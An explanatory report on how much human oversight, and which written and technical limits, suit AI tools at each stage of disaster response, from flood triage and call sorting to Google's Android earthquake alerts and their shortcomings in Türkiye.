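# Human oversight and operational boundaries for AI in disaster response

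## How disaster response works and where AI enters it

Disaster response is the work of protecting people, property and the environment just before and after a hazard such as a flood, wildfire or earthquake strikes. It comes after preparedness (plans, training, equipment) and before recovery (rebuilding, housing, money). Under US federal guidance, the response ends once the immediate threat has passed and someone has made a first estimate of the damage. Fire services, police, ambulance crews, hospitals, utilities and charities do most of the work, while emergency managers mostly coordinate it.

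Many of these organisations now use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast floods, find damaged buildings in aerial pictures, sort emergency calls or draft public warnings. For each use, they must decide what can be done with the software's output before a person has to agree to it. Human oversight covers who checks the output and when. An operational boundary is the set of written and technically enforced limits on where, when, on what inputs and for what actions staff may use a system. Both depend on who decides what in an ordinary disaster, so this section covers that first.

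### A flood, from the river gauge to the rescue boat

A river flood in an American county illustrates a fairly typical sequence of disaster response, though titles and legal powers differ between states and even more between countries.

When an upstream gauge shows that a river has risen a metre in three hours, government forecasters combine the reading with rainfall data, run a river model and issue a flood warning. They have the authority to issue the warning but not to order an evacuation. AI enters at the forecasting stage. A conventional river model calculates the flow from physical equations, while a machine-learning model learns from past records how rainfall upstream affects the flow downstream.

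The county's emergency manager reads the warning and judges whether to wake people up. An elected official, such as a mayor, a county executive or the governor, usually decides whether to declare an emergency or order an evacuation. How directly the manager reports to an elected official varies. In the survey behind Argonne National Laboratory's *Emergency Management Organizational Structures, Staffing, and Capacity Study* (2025), 36% of local respondents said that the chief emergency management official reports directly to an elected board or council, and 24% said a professional administrator. Some managers answer to the fire chief in normal times and to the county's chief executive once an emergency begins. One official said the job carries responsibility for everything but no authority.

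Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are attractive at this point because the manager has too much to read. *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) quotes an official on the trouble of flipping through a 120-page plan during an incident. A language model can find the relevant page, summarize the incoming reports and draft the warning for the mayor to approve.

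When a flood reaches people's houses, they phone for help. A dispatcher takes each call, works out where the caller is and how serious the emergency is, and sends a crew. In a large flood, calls come in faster than dispatchers can answer them, and twenty may be about the same street. Call-sorting software transcribes and translates calls, groups duplicates and proposes an order of priority. Researchers have built similar tools for social media. *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025), a review of 51 studies, describes one such platform, called AIDR. People label a small batch of posts from a disaster, a model learns from the labels and sorts the rest, and people label more batches as events change.

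In a flood, an incident commander, often a senior fire officer, directs the rescue crews and decides which boat goes to which street. The commander can't see the next street, but drones, aircraft and satellites can supply pictures of it, and image-analysis software marks roofs with people on them, collapsed houses and roads that a truck can still use. These tools are already used in real disasters. According to Data-Smart City Solutions, Thomas Manzini, a researcher who has also worked as a firefighter, deployed AI systems in response to hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024.

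If the commander has four boats and needs nine, the request for more goes to the emergency operations centre, where officials from fire, police, transport, health and other departments share information and find what the crews lack. The centre normally leaves tactics to the commander. Its staff borrow boats from the next county, decide which of two incidents gets the helicopter, and open shelters. These centres have no standard structure. *Emergency Operations Center structures in public offices of emergency management*, a study based on surveys and agency documents, found five models in use and none decisively better than the others. Resource-allocation software belongs in the centre, where it can take a list of needs and a list of boats, trucks or beds and propose a match. One system in Domfeh and Dancy's review matches displaced households to temporary housing partly by their social and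 demographic data, which raises questions of fairness as well as logistics.

The people the boats rescue need shelter, food and often medicine. An aid coordinator, at a Red Cross chapter in this county or at a United Nations agency in a larger crisis abroad, works out which organisation will serve which place. A mayor cannot simply give orders to a charity, so the coordinator relies mostly on persuasion.

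All the software described so far produces something for a person to read. An AI agent is a language model connected to other programs, so it can carry out a step as well as suggest one. It could publish the warning, reassign the boat or order the camp beds. An agent could work at any point in the chain, and the permissions staff give it determine whether the agent or a person makes the decision.

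### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe how much control a person keeps over an AI system. With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve each AI recommendation before it takes effect. Greenberg and Anderson report that public safety agencies in one US city are building dispatch software that automates emergency notifications but requires a person to approve them.

With a *human on the loop*, the AI acts within set limits while a person watches and can intervene. For example, a search drone might fly its own pattern over flooded streets and drop lower when its camera picks up body heat. The pilot watches the feed and can take the controls, but does not approve each turn.

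With a *human out of the loop*, the AI acts without routine supervision, though people can still switch it off. Earthquake early warning is the standard example. Sensors detect the first, weaker waves, and the system brakes trains before the strong shaking arrives, faster than anyone could read the data. Much of this automation is older and simpler than what people now call AI, but the human role is the same.

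Engineers also use finer scales, called levels of automation, and real systems often mix the three arrangements. People also use the terms loosely. Greenberg and Anderson include "human-in-the-loop" among their guiding principles, but they define it as AI augmenting human judgment while officials remain accountable for decisions based on its output. This is a weaker condition than requiring officials to approve every recommendation, because a mayor can be accountable for automatic text messages without having seen any of them.

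### How alerts go wrong

Most of the systems in the flood produce a score, such as the likelihood that a roof has people on it, and raise an alert when the score passes a set level, called the *threshold*. A *false positive* is an alert where nothing is wrong, and a *false negative* is a real case that the system fails to flag. *Precision* is the share of alerts that are correct, and the *base rate* is the share of real cases among all those the system examines.

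Suppose a drone photographs 10,000 roofs and 50 of them have people on them, a base rate of 0.5%. The software finds 45 of the 50 and wrongly flags 2% of the 9,950 empty roofs, or 199. The operator gets 244 alerts, of which 45 are real, a precision of 18%. At half a minute per picture, one person needs about two hours to go through them.

| Invented example, 10,000 roofs | Roofs with people | Found | Missed (false negatives) | False positives | Precision |
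|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 50 | 45 | 5 | 199 | 18% |
| High threshold | 50 | 35 | 15 | 20 | 64% |
| Low threshold, worse flood | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 180 | 83% |

Raising the threshold removes most of the false alarms but misses ten more families. Every setting involves this trade-off, and choosing one is a judgment about lives and boats that a software supplier has no standing to make. In the last row, the software and threshold are the same as in the first, yet precision rises from 18% to 83% because more roofs have people on them. A precision figure from one disaster is therefore a poor guide to the next unless the base rates are close.

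Headline results in the research literature often leave this out. Domfeh and Dancy cite a review that found accuracy of up to 99% for wildfire detection. That figure may be excellent or close to worthless, depending on how many of the test cases contained a fire. In the first row of the table, software that never flagged any roof would be 99.5% accurate, because 9,950 of the 10,000 roofs are empty. Domfeh and Dancy also report that AIDR reached an AUC of 80% after an earthquake in Pakistan, which means it had an 80% chance of scoring a randomly chosen relevant post above a randomly chosen irrelevant one. AUC is a fair test of ranking, but it does not give the share of alerts that would be correct at any particular threshold.

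### Few staff and many products

Keeping a person in or on the loop requires staff, and American emergency management has few to spare. Argonne National Laboratory found that 57% of local agencies have at most one permanent full-time employee, including 22% that have none. Only 9% have more than five. Among directors of agencies with no permanent full-time staff, 62% also have other professional duties.

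The laboratory contacted 7,164 local agencies, and 1,689 (23.6%) answered. The low response rate probably makes agencies look better staffed than they are, because small agencies have fewer staff and answered less often. About 20% of agencies serving fewer than 50,000 people answered, compared with about 41% of those serving more than 500,000. Among the small agencies, 73% have one full-time employee or fewer, compared with 2% of the large ones. The figures also don't cover the other work these employees do. An emergency management director in Saluda County, South Carolina, told ProPublica that his team of six also handles the county's IT department and a spay and neuter programme.

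Many AI products that could support emergency management are already for sale. For *AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Jensen, Riposo and colleagues (2026) searched for products that could support any of 45 emergency management tasks. They narrowed 1,892 candidates to 1,179 products from 717 companies. Of these products, 53% serve the response phase. Nearly half are general-purpose tools that were not designed for emergencies and have no record of use in them.

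Some of their findings bear on oversight. About 78% of the products stop working without a continuous internet connection, which a flood may well cut. About 68% of the companies do not advertise round-the-clock technical help. Companies claim to meet either of the two main standards for governing AI for fewer than 1% of the products. Outside auditors can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard. The other standard, a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has no certification, so buyers cannot independently check a company's claim to meet it.

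Jensen and colleagues worked almost entirely from public information. Language models did much of the collecting, and people verified the results. They did not test the products or observe who uses them, and they fairly point out that a company may govern its AI well without advertising it. But a county with one employee and no IT department has little information beyond what the company publishes.

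### What practitioners want and what they fear

For Greenberg and Anderson's study, Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, held workshops and interviews between December 2025 and March 2026 with 49 participants from 37 government, nonprofit, intergovernmental and academic organisations. The participants identified 40 uses for AI. They most valued uses that improve situational awareness, a current and shared picture of what is happening, by predicting impacts and combining reports from many sources into one view. "We're still hand jamming that information and it's 2026," said one county official. Uses in planning came up about half as often. Many participants also wanted AI to reduce their work on grants, budgets and email. One state official already uses an internal language model to prepare requests for federal disaster declarations and said the work now takes hours instead of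 days.

Foubert, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Role of AI in Emergency Management*, interviewed 32 emergency management professionals across the United States and counted 136 uses in seven categories. The difference between 40 and 136 probably reflects how finely each team divided its material. Foubert and colleagues also describe the commercial products as extremely costly and typically narrow. RAND similarly found that most products cover only part of a task and that an agency would have to combine several.

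Participants in the Aspen Digital workshops worried mostly about judgment. They doubted the accuracy of current models and were concerned about privacy, losing oversight, and eroding the experience and empathy that the job depends on. Where an organisation had not approved any chatbot, managers suspected that staff were using one anyway and that less experienced staff would not catch its mistakes. Few participants feared losing their jobs, because most offices have very few staff. Some worried about falling so far behind that they could not understand or challenge what others did based on AI.

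Similar concerns appear in Sudan's war. *Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict* (2026) draws on 15 interviews about the Emergency Response Rooms, the volunteer groups that organise aid there. Its themes include unclear responsibility for work done with AI, the need to keep sensitive information out of AI systems, and how emergency pressure limits reliance on them.

Neither group of interviewees is a representative sample, and the Aspen Digital participants joined an initiative whose stated purpose is to spread useful AI through the profession. The Markle Foundation, which launched that initiative, also paid for the RAND survey. People who join such an initiative are likely to be enthusiastic about AI, so their doubts carry more weight. When asked what matters most in choosing an AI product, however, participants named performance most often and cost next. The risk of error or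 misuse came eleventh out of fourteen, although some participants may have counted errors under performance.

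## Deciding which tasks AI supports and which it decides

A dispatcher's work has several steps, from locating the caller to sending a crew, and an agency has to decide for each one what it will let AI do. Software might transcribe an address perfectly but choose poorly which caller should get the only free ambulance, so the question of whether AI should handle emergency calls is too broad to answer as a whole.

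### Splitting a job into stages

A common starting point from engineering is *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which divides work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. The main criteria for judging a design are its effects on the workload, understanding of the situation, complacency and skills of the people who work with it. The machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision are secondary criteria.

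When responders rescue people from flooded roofs, a drone gathers information, image software analyses it, someone chooses which boat goes to which street, and someone tells the crew to go. An agency could reasonably let the drone fly itself and the software mark roofs without human help, but have the software only propose where the boats go and leave the order to the incident commander.

Engineers often describe how far a computer takes over choosing and acting with a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised in 1978 for undersea vehicles. At level one the computer offers no help. Over the next three levels it lists the options, narrows them down and recommends one. At level five it carries out its recommendation if a person approves, and at level six it goes ahead unless the person objects within a limited time. At level seven it acts and then reports what it did,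 and by level ten it acts on its own and ignores the person. Human in the loop corresponds to level five or lower, and human on the loop to roughly levels six and seven.

If nobody is looking at the screen at 3 a.m., the boat stays where it is at level five but leaves at level six. Either could be the worse mistake, and the difference is easy to miss in a sales demonstration. A county with one emergency management employee should ask a supplier what the product does when nobody responds, because "human oversight" could describe both levels.

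The stages also overlap, so analysis can in effect become a decision. If dispatchers always work from the top of a ranked list of emergency calls, the software that ranks the calls in effect determines who gets help first. The same happens if a commander sees only the roofs that the software has marked. Errors also accumulate across stages. If each of four automated stages is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all four are right only 81% of the time.

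The four stages are best used as a checklist to ensure that no decision is automated unnoticed. They are a poor guide to how well staff will perform afterwards. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with another researcher's criticism that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems and that their predictions often don't match what happens in practice.

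### Six tests for each stage

After dividing a task into stages, an agency can ask six questions about each stage: how much time there is, whether anyone can undo the action, what harm each kind of error could cause, whether staff can check the AI's output, how closely the event resembles past ones, and whether the choice trades one value against another.

The time available for review is the easiest factor to measure. Spending two hours checking pictures of roofs is fine for mapping damaged houses but far too slow for rescuing families from rising water. Even a ten-second review is too slow for an earthquake alert. In between, an agency can often speed up review instead of dropping it. It can add a second reviewer, or show the roofs most likely to have people stranded on them first so that boats can leave before the review is finished.

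Some actions within a single job are much easier to reverse than others. Staff can relabel a photograph without any loss, and can recall a boat after five minutes with a loss of ten minutes, but they cannot undo the evacuation of a nursing home, which is dangerous for frail residents even when it goes well. Designers of automated systems usually recommend small, reversible actions, but disasters often don't allow them. Sometimes, though, an agency can separate out a reversible step. For example, software could alert the nearest crew to get ready while a dispatcher decides whether to send it.

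Ranking an emergency call too high rarely does as much harm as ranking it too low. If call-sorting software ranks a sprained ankle too high, it wastes a crew's time, but if it ranks a heart attack too low, the caller may die. An agency can therefore let the software move calls up the queue by itself but require a dispatcher to move one down. Similarly, the software can link twenty calls from one street but should not close any of them, because one may be about a different house. If the software moves most calls up, however, the queue no longer helps dispatchers prioritize.

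Software's output is easy to check when a reviewer can look at the same evidence. Anyone can look at a picture of a roof and say whether there are people on it. A score for how vulnerable a district is is much harder to check, because there is no correct score to compare it with. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review by a consortium of European academies for the European Commission, gives an example from Burkina Faso. Researchers used the same data to rank the country's communes by social vulnerability in two ways. One method, an international index called INFORM, chose weights according to theory, and the other derived them statistically from the data. Many of the communes that ranked most vulnerable under INFORM ranked least vulnerable under the other method, and vice versa. An aid coordinator who received only one ranking could not have known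 that the other method gave such different results.

SAPEA points out that requiring a person to approve an AI system's advice keeps authority with that person only if they can understand the advice and question it. If staff can't check an output, their agency should treat it as one opinion among several, or not use it.

AI systems learn from records of past events, so it matters how closely a new event resembles them. According to SAPEA, AI performs best on hazards that occur often and in similar conditions, and a flood model that works in one river basin may fail in the next because the rivers or the sensors differ. Climate change makes old records a worse guide everywhere. Serious crises are also rare, so the systems may have few examples to learn from.

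Current models can be overconfident, especially when they are wrong, so they may not reliably report low confidence in unfamiliar conditions. An agency that sends a person only the cases its software marks as uncertain may miss the cases that most need human review. SAPEA recommends combining AI forecasts with conventional physical models, since the two tend to have different weaknesses. A duty officer could treat a large disagreement between them as a reason to look more closely.

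A choice depends on values when no amount of further data would settle it. Suppose one helicopter can reach either a dialysis patient or a family of four before dark. Software can estimate the flying times and perhaps the chances of survival, but it can't determine how much a greater risk to one person should count against a smaller risk to four. Officials can make some of these choices in advance, as when an aid fund commits to pay out automatically once a forecast passes a set level. People still make the choice in such cases, with more time to debate it.

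If a stage involves a trade-off between values that nobody has settled beforehand, or produces something that staff can't check, a person should make the choice, regardless of the results of the other tests. If there is no time for a person to act, the agency must either automate the action or accept that it won't happen. In all other cases, the agency has to judge whether review is worth the delay, and simple arithmetic helps.

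### The arithmetic of waiting for a reviewer

An agency should automate an action if

machine error rate × harm < reviewed error rate × harm + cost of delay.

Letting the software act at once is better if it causes less harm per case, on average, than having a person review each case first, including any harm from the delay. Suppose the software is wrong in 5% of cases, errors remain in 2% after a person reviews its output, and each error does 100 units of harm. Acting at once then causes an average of 5 units of harm per case. Review causes 2 units from the remaining errors, plus the harm from the delay. If the delay causes 1 unit, review is better, with a total of 3 units against 5. If the delay causes 10, automation is better, with 5 units against 12.

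Review breaks even when the harm from waiting equals the difference between the error rates multiplied by the harm from an error, which is 3 units here. If each minute of waiting adds half a unit of harm, review reaches that point at six minutes. A limit in minutes is probably more useful to a duty officer than the formula.

| Invented example, harm of 100 per error | Software acts at once | Person reviews first | Better choice |
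|---|---|---|---|
| Errors 5% and 2%, delay costs 1 | 5 | 2 + 1 = 3 | Review |
| Errors 5% and 2%, delay costs 10 | 5 | 2 + 10 = 12 | Automate |
| Unfamiliar flood, errors 20% and 6%, delay costs 10 | 20 | 6 + 10 = 16 | Review |

In the last row, the queue is as long as in the row above, but the flood is unlike those in the training data. Both the software and the reviewer make more mistakes, but the software's error rate rises more, so review becomes the better choice again. An agency that based its decision on ordinary floods would automate here, when review is better.

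The formula also treats all errors as equally harmful. Suppose a miss does 100 units of harm and a false alarm only 5. Suppose also that the software's 5% error rate is made up of 1% misses and 4% false alarms, and that the 2% remaining after review is made up of 0.5% misses and 1.5% false alarms. Acting at once then causes an average of 1.2 units of harm per case. Review causes about 0.6, plus any harm from the delay. If the delay adds 1 unit, automation does less harm, although review did less in the first row of the table with the same overall error rates. An agency that knows only a product's overall error rate can't use the rule properly.

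Even with the right error rates, an average doesn't show the risk of many errors happening at once. A tired dispatcher makes mistakes one call at a time, and a colleague may catch some of them, but a faulty software update could misdirect every call in the county in the same way on the same night. An average also doesn't show who is harmed. If most of the 5% are callers who don't speak English, the overall figure may look acceptable even though the service is failing them as a group.

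The reviewed error rate is the hardest to obtain because it depends on how carefully people check under pressure. An agency that guesses the rate will probably guess too low.

The harm from delay is partly the agency's own doing, because review queues grow long when there are few reviewers. A long queue then makes automation look better. Many American agencies have one employee or none. Applied without thought, the formula would lead them to automate a great deal, when it may be better to hire someone or borrow staff from the next county.

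Finally, the formula compares only two arrangements. Software can also act at once and have a person review the action afterwards, which works well when the action is easy to undo. Or it can act only on the clear cases and pass the rest to a person, if its confidence scores are reliable. The formula also doesn't account for legal authority, and a result that favors automation doesn't entitle a mayor to hand over the power to order an evacuation.

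### Lists of what people and machines do better

An older approach is to list what humans and machines each do better. The psychologist Paul Fitts published such a list in 1951, and later versions are called HABA-MABA ("humans are better at, machines are better at"). SAPEA uses a version that adds a third heading for AI.

AI is suited to tasks with a lot of data and a fairly stable pattern, such as reading satellite images, monitoring sensor networks, forecasting weather, combining standardised datasets, and finding good solutions to logistics problems with many constraints. People are better at judging whether a source is reliable, spotting a disinformation campaign, and noticing when events have made an earlier assessment out of date. They also learn things that sensors don't record, such as which bridge locals avoid or which two agencies aren't speaking to each other. Even official documents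 can need this kind of interpretation. SAPEA cites research that described humanitarian situation reports as "fundamentally confused".

The review then names four areas where agencies should not rely on AI:

- Moral decisions that trade competing interests or rights against each other. AI can't take part in the democratic argument that settles such conflicts, and it is doubtful whether it has a mandate to decide them.
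- Situations that depend on local context and culture which the data do not contain.
- New kinds of crisis for which no training data exist, where people have to rethink what the problem is.
- Building trust and maintaining relationships, including between governments with competing interests.

Some of these exclusions are firmer than others. The moral one rests mainly on who has the right to decide, so better software would not remove it. The exclusions for local context and new crises are largely claims about what AI can do, which become outdated quickly. SAPEA mentions progress in forecasting rare tropical cyclones unlike those in a model's training data. It also says that research on language models in crises is still sparse, so SAPEA relies on general findings about their errors. An agency should retest these limits periodically.

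The exclusion for new crises is also hard to apply, because staff may not recognise at first that a crisis is new. A river manager may only realise this when the gauge passes the highest level on record. Such a limit needs a trigger that staff can observe, such as a water level or a type of building missing from the training data.

SAPEA also raises a deeper objection to all such lists. The classic schemes for assigning tasks to machines assume one operator and a stable setting, such as a pilot in a cockpit. In a disaster, many people and several systems act at once, and their roles change by the hour. Suppose software reassigns a boat at 2:10. At 2:11 the incident commander radios the same boat to go to another street, while the emergency operations centre has already promised it to a neighbouring county. Each decision may be sensible given the information available to whoever or whatever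 made it, but three groups of people now expect the same boat. Giving the software more autonomy can make this worse, because people lose track of what is happening.

Besides dividing the work well, an agency has to make sure that everyone who depends on a decision can see what the software has done and redirect it if necessary. Before automating a stage, it should list who else uses the information and who else commands the same crews. Lists that divide tasks between people and AI also leave out how automation affects people's skills. SAPEA warns that heavy reliance on language models can erode critical thinking, and that officials who routinely hand over hard moral choices may get worse at making them. Most of the commercial products depend on an internet connection, so if it fails, staff may suddenly need skills they have not practised.

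Researchers have studied how much human control suits weapons, automated vehicles and medical systems. For crisis management, SAPEA found no evidence, as of December 2025, on which level of control suits which application. It may have missed something, because a small group wrote the rapid review in under six months. Still, an agency that sorts its tasks today is relying on argument and on experience borrowed from other fields, and it would be good to replace some of that reasoning with evidence.

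### An experiment in which AI beat people

Some researchers are more optimistic about AI making decisions by itself. *Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management* (Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues, 2025) reports that its AI decision-maker was 38.93% more accurate than people with experience of disasters. If AI decides that much better, requiring human approval could lead to avoidable deaths, so the experiment deserves a close look.

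Each scenario in the experiment had five steps. The decision-maker had to judge, in order, whether a tweet and its picture were informative about a disaster, which of four humanitarian categories a post belonged to, whether a post showed severe damage, whether a satellite image showed major damage, and whether a drone image showed a destroyed building. At every step, a classifier (software that sorts items into categories) gave each possible answer a confidence score. A second program, trained by trial and error, used only these scores to either pick an answer or request more data. It gained one point for a correct answer, lost five for a wrong one and lost one for each request.

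The 61 human participants were 30 volunteers, 19 disaster victims and 12 people involved in rescue or relief, whom the paper calls stakeholders. The researchers found them through Facebook, LinkedIn and personal contacts, and 52 were Indian. They answered the same kinds of question in a web application, without seeing the classifiers' scores.

The AI got 88% of the answers right and the people got 63.34%, a gap of about 25 percentage points, or 38.93% of the human score. Always picking the answer with the highest classifier score would have been right 82.01% of the time, so about three quarters of the AI's lead came from ordinary classifiers. The structured decision-making that the paper proposes added about six points.

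All five steps are labelling tasks, which belong to the analysis stage. Nobody in the experiment chose where to send a boat or whether to evacuate a street. The program drew a random record at each step, so the five items in a scenario did not concern the same place. A request for more data brought up a different post or picture, whereas a real dispatcher would ask the same caller another question.

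The answer key also favoured the AI. The researchers counted minor damage as major damage in the satellite images and as no damage in the drone images. The classifiers had learned these conventions from tens of thousands of examples, while the participants had a tutorial, so some of the participants' wrong answers may have been accurate descriptions of a building. The stakeholders, who work in rescue and relief, scored 65.22%, and the victims, who had lived through a disaster, scored 65.80%. If the test measured skill in disaster response, the stakeholders should have done better than the victims.

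The AI was also tested only on disasters it had seen in training. Dcruz and colleagues split tweets from seven disasters in 2017 between training and testing, and all the drone images came from Hurricane Michael. The results therefore measure how well the system labels more material from those disasters, which is much easier than labeling material from a new one.

The 88% average also obscures weak results where they would matter most. The drone classifier found only 47% of the images with destroyed buildings. Another classifier found 51% of the posts about affected people, a category that includes the injured, the missing and the dead. Near-perfect results on the satellite images offset much of this weakness in the average.

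Some of the reported figures are also inconsistent. The paper gives the AI a perfect score of 5 in 1,736 of 1,809 scenarios, but an average score of 1.4. Even if every other scenario had received the lowest possible score of −5, the average would have been about 4.6. The claim of 60.94% greater stability compares the standard deviation of accuracy for the classifiers alone, 0.3841, with that for the full system, 0.15. For single answers that are either right or wrong, an accuracy of 82.01% always gives a standard deviation of 0.3841. An accuracy of 88% would give about 0.32, and it gives roughly 0.15 only after averaging over groups of five answers. The comparison was therefore probably between single answers and averages of five, and most of the gain in stability would then be an artefact.

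The experiment supports letting software do the first sorting, because classifiers can apply a fixed set of labels to many posts and pictures more consistently than people with little training, and they don't get tired. It provides little evidence about who should decide what happens next, and Dcruz and colleagues write that practical use would need legal and ethical checks and safeguards for irreversible decisions.

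A more informative study would test experienced dispatchers or commanders on a disaster that was new to the software. Some would work alone and others with the AI's output, and the researchers would compare both groups with the AI acting alone, scoring all three on where the crews went and whom they reached.

### Sorting common tasks

The same software can need different limits on the same day, depending on how scarce resources are. While there are enough boats for every request, matching boats to streets is a logistics problem, and a poor match wastes some fuel and time. Once there are nine requests and four boats, the software's ranking determines who waits, and that ranking reflects someone's view of whose need is greater. An agency should therefore specify when a task changes from logistics to rationing and a person takes over the decision.

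The allocations in the table assume that the county has trained staff on duty and has tested the software on local data. If it hasn't tested the software, the AI should only make suggestions for the tasks in the first four rows.

| Task | What AI may do | What people decide | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting aerial images | Sort all images and put likely damage or people first | Whether to act on an image, and when to search the low-ranked ones | Large volume, easy to check and easy to redo |
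| Flying a search drone | Fly the pattern within a set area | Where to search, and when to take over the controls | Little time for approvals, and a pilot can correct the route |
| Transcribing and grouping calls | Transcribe, translate and link likely duplicates | Whether to close a call | A wrongly closed call may leave someone without help |
| Prioritising calls | Move a call up the queue and suggest a crew | Whether to move a call down, and whom to send | Ranking a call too low can kill |
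| Assigning boats and crews | Propose matches and show travel times | The assignment, especially when there are too few boats | Other people command the same crews, and shortages turn matching into rationing |
| Drafting a public warning | Draft and translate the text | The content, the area and whether to send it | Quick to check, but impossible to recall once people have acted on it |
| Ranking districts by vulnerability | Offer a ranking alongside one from another method | Which districts need help first, using local knowledge | No correct answer to check against |
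| Ordering an evacuation | Forecast the water level and estimate traffic and shelter needs | Whether, when and whom to evacuate | Hard to undo, dangerous for some residents and reserved for officials |
| Rationing scarce aid | Count needs and show who would go without under each option | The criteria and disputed cases | A trade-off between people's interests, for which someone must answer |

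## Tasks where the machine must act before a person can

An earthquake alert can't wait for a dispatcher's approval, because the shaking would arrive while the dispatcher was still reading it. People can control such a system only in advance, by choosing the threshold at which it acts, the action it takes, and a stop rule, which is the condition for cancelling an action or switching the system off. Some aid funds similarly pay out as soon as a flood forecast passes an agreed level. A person would have time to approve these payments, but aid that waits for a new decision has tended to arrive months late.

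### From the first shaking to the phone

Nobody can predict an earthquake, so early warning starts only once one is under way. A breaking fault sends out fast P-waves, which do little damage, and S-waves, which travel at roughly half the speed and cause most of the damage. Phone networks carry signals far faster than either wave travels, so sensors near the epicentre can detect the P-waves and trigger warnings to people further away before the S-waves arrive. In Harvard EPS's *When the Earth shook, phones saved lives* (2026), the seismologist Mostafa Mousavi, who also works for Google, puts the warning time at a few seconds to a minute or two.

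Japan, Mexico and the United States run networks of dedicated seismometers for this purpose, while Google uses Android phones. When a phone that is plugged in and lying still detects a jolt, it sends the reading and its rough location to a server. The server compares readings from many phones. If the pattern fits an earthquake, it estimates the earthquake's position and magnitude, works out how far the shaking will spread and alerts the phones in that area.

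Google set the thresholds and actions beforehand. The system sends nothing for earthquakes with an estimated magnitude below 4.5. It sends a "Be Aware" notification where it expects weak shaking, and this stays silent on a phone set to Do Not Disturb. It sends a "Take Action" alert where it expects moderate or stronger shaking, and this fills the screen and sounds a loud alarm regardless of the phone's settings. Google has since added a level between the two.

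*Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) gives timings for these steps in a magnitude 6.2 earthquake under the Sea of Marmara, off Türkiye, on 23 April 2025. The last column of the table assumes that strong waves travel at 3.5 km a second, the upper end of the range Mousavi gives in Simon (2026), *The smartphone system that detected seismic activity and saved lives in Venezuela*.

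| Seconds after the start | Estimated magnitude | What the system did | Distance strong waves had travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 4.8 | Detected the earthquake and, within half a second, sent the first "Be Aware" alerts | 19 km |
| About 9 | 5.0 | Sent the first "Take Action" alerts | 32 km |
| 12.7 | 5.8 | Enlarged both alert areas | 44 km |
| 17.1 | 6.0 | Sent the last alerts | 60 km |

People within about 20 km of the epicentre could get little or no warning, however good the software. If a person had spent ten seconds reviewing the first alert, that distance would have grown by 35 km. Istanbul, 75 km away, got its alert about five seconds before the shaking, so a six-second review would have delayed the alert until after the shaking began.

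More than 16 million phones received an alert. Mousavi and colleagues calculate that 90% of the people in the area that shook could have received a correct alert in time if they had an online Android phone. The median warning was 56 seconds and the precision was 99%. These figures are for weak shaking, which many people don't notice.

The urgent alert failed almost completely for the roughly 8 million people exposed to moderate shaking. About 1% of them were in places that received it, and it arrived there 7 to 18 seconds after the shaking. The final magnitude estimate was 6.0 instead of 6.2, and that small error made the urgent alert area too small to include all the towns it should have. Most of these people already had the milder notification, which they could see at 12:49 in the afternoon. Mousavi and colleagues concede that it would have woken few of them at night. Mousavi and colleagues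 all work for Google, which makes the concession more believable.

In an earlier, more favorable company account, *Android Earthquake Alerts*, Stogaitis (2025) put the first alert at 8.0 seconds and wrote that people who felt moderate to strong shaking had between a few seconds and 20 seconds of warning. Both accounts can be right about the warning only if the milder notification counts as a warning.

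The alerts may also have weakened the system's sensors, because phones need to lie still to detect an earthquake and millions of people had just picked theirs up. An aftershock came about two minutes later, while waves from the main earthquake were still arriving. Turkish networks measured its magnitude as 4.7 and 5.9. Google's system estimated 4.1, below the minimum for an alert, so it sent none.

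### 469 urgent alerts

Google's system has issued very few false alerts. *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025), the company's paper in *Science*, reports that the system detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month over three years. According to Live Science, it had issued alerts for 1,279 events by March 2024, and only three were false. Thunderstorms set off two of them, and a mass notification that made many phones vibrate at once set off the third. The Straits Times' *How some Venezuelans' Android smartphones warned of deadly quakes* reports that Google apologised for another false alarm, in Brazil in February 2025, after that count ended.

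The figure of one false alert in about 430 leaves out real earthquakes whose size the system got wrong. At 04:17 on 6 February 2023, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck southern Türkiye. According to Neowin's *Google's Android earthquake alerts missed key warnings in Turkey's deadly quakes*, the system estimated a magnitude of 4.5 after 7.1 seconds and never went above 4.9. A magnitude 7.8 earthquake releases about 22,000 times as much energy as a magnitude 4.9 earthquake.

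Google sent 469 urgent alerts for the first earthquake. About half a million phones got the milder notification, which would not have sounded on a phone set to Do Not Disturb. According to the BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*, ten million people within 98 miles (158 km) of the epicentre could have received the urgent alert, which would have given them up to 35 seconds to find safety. Later that day, the system estimated a second earthquake, of magnitude 7.5, at no more than 6.3 and sent 8,158 urgent alerts. More than 55,000 people died in the two earthquakes.

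No reviewer could have corrected the estimate in 35 seconds. People could have examined the results closely afterwards and published them, but this took far too long. BBC reporters spent months in the affected towns without finding anyone who had received the urgent alert before the first earthquake. Google told them in 2023 that the system had "performed well". More than two years passed before its researchers published what went wrong.

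Google's researchers have since changed the algorithm and rerun it on data from the first earthquake. It generated 10 million urgent alerts and 67 million milder ones. The result is encouraging, but the rerun was not an independent test because the researchers already knew about this earthquake when they changed the algorithm.

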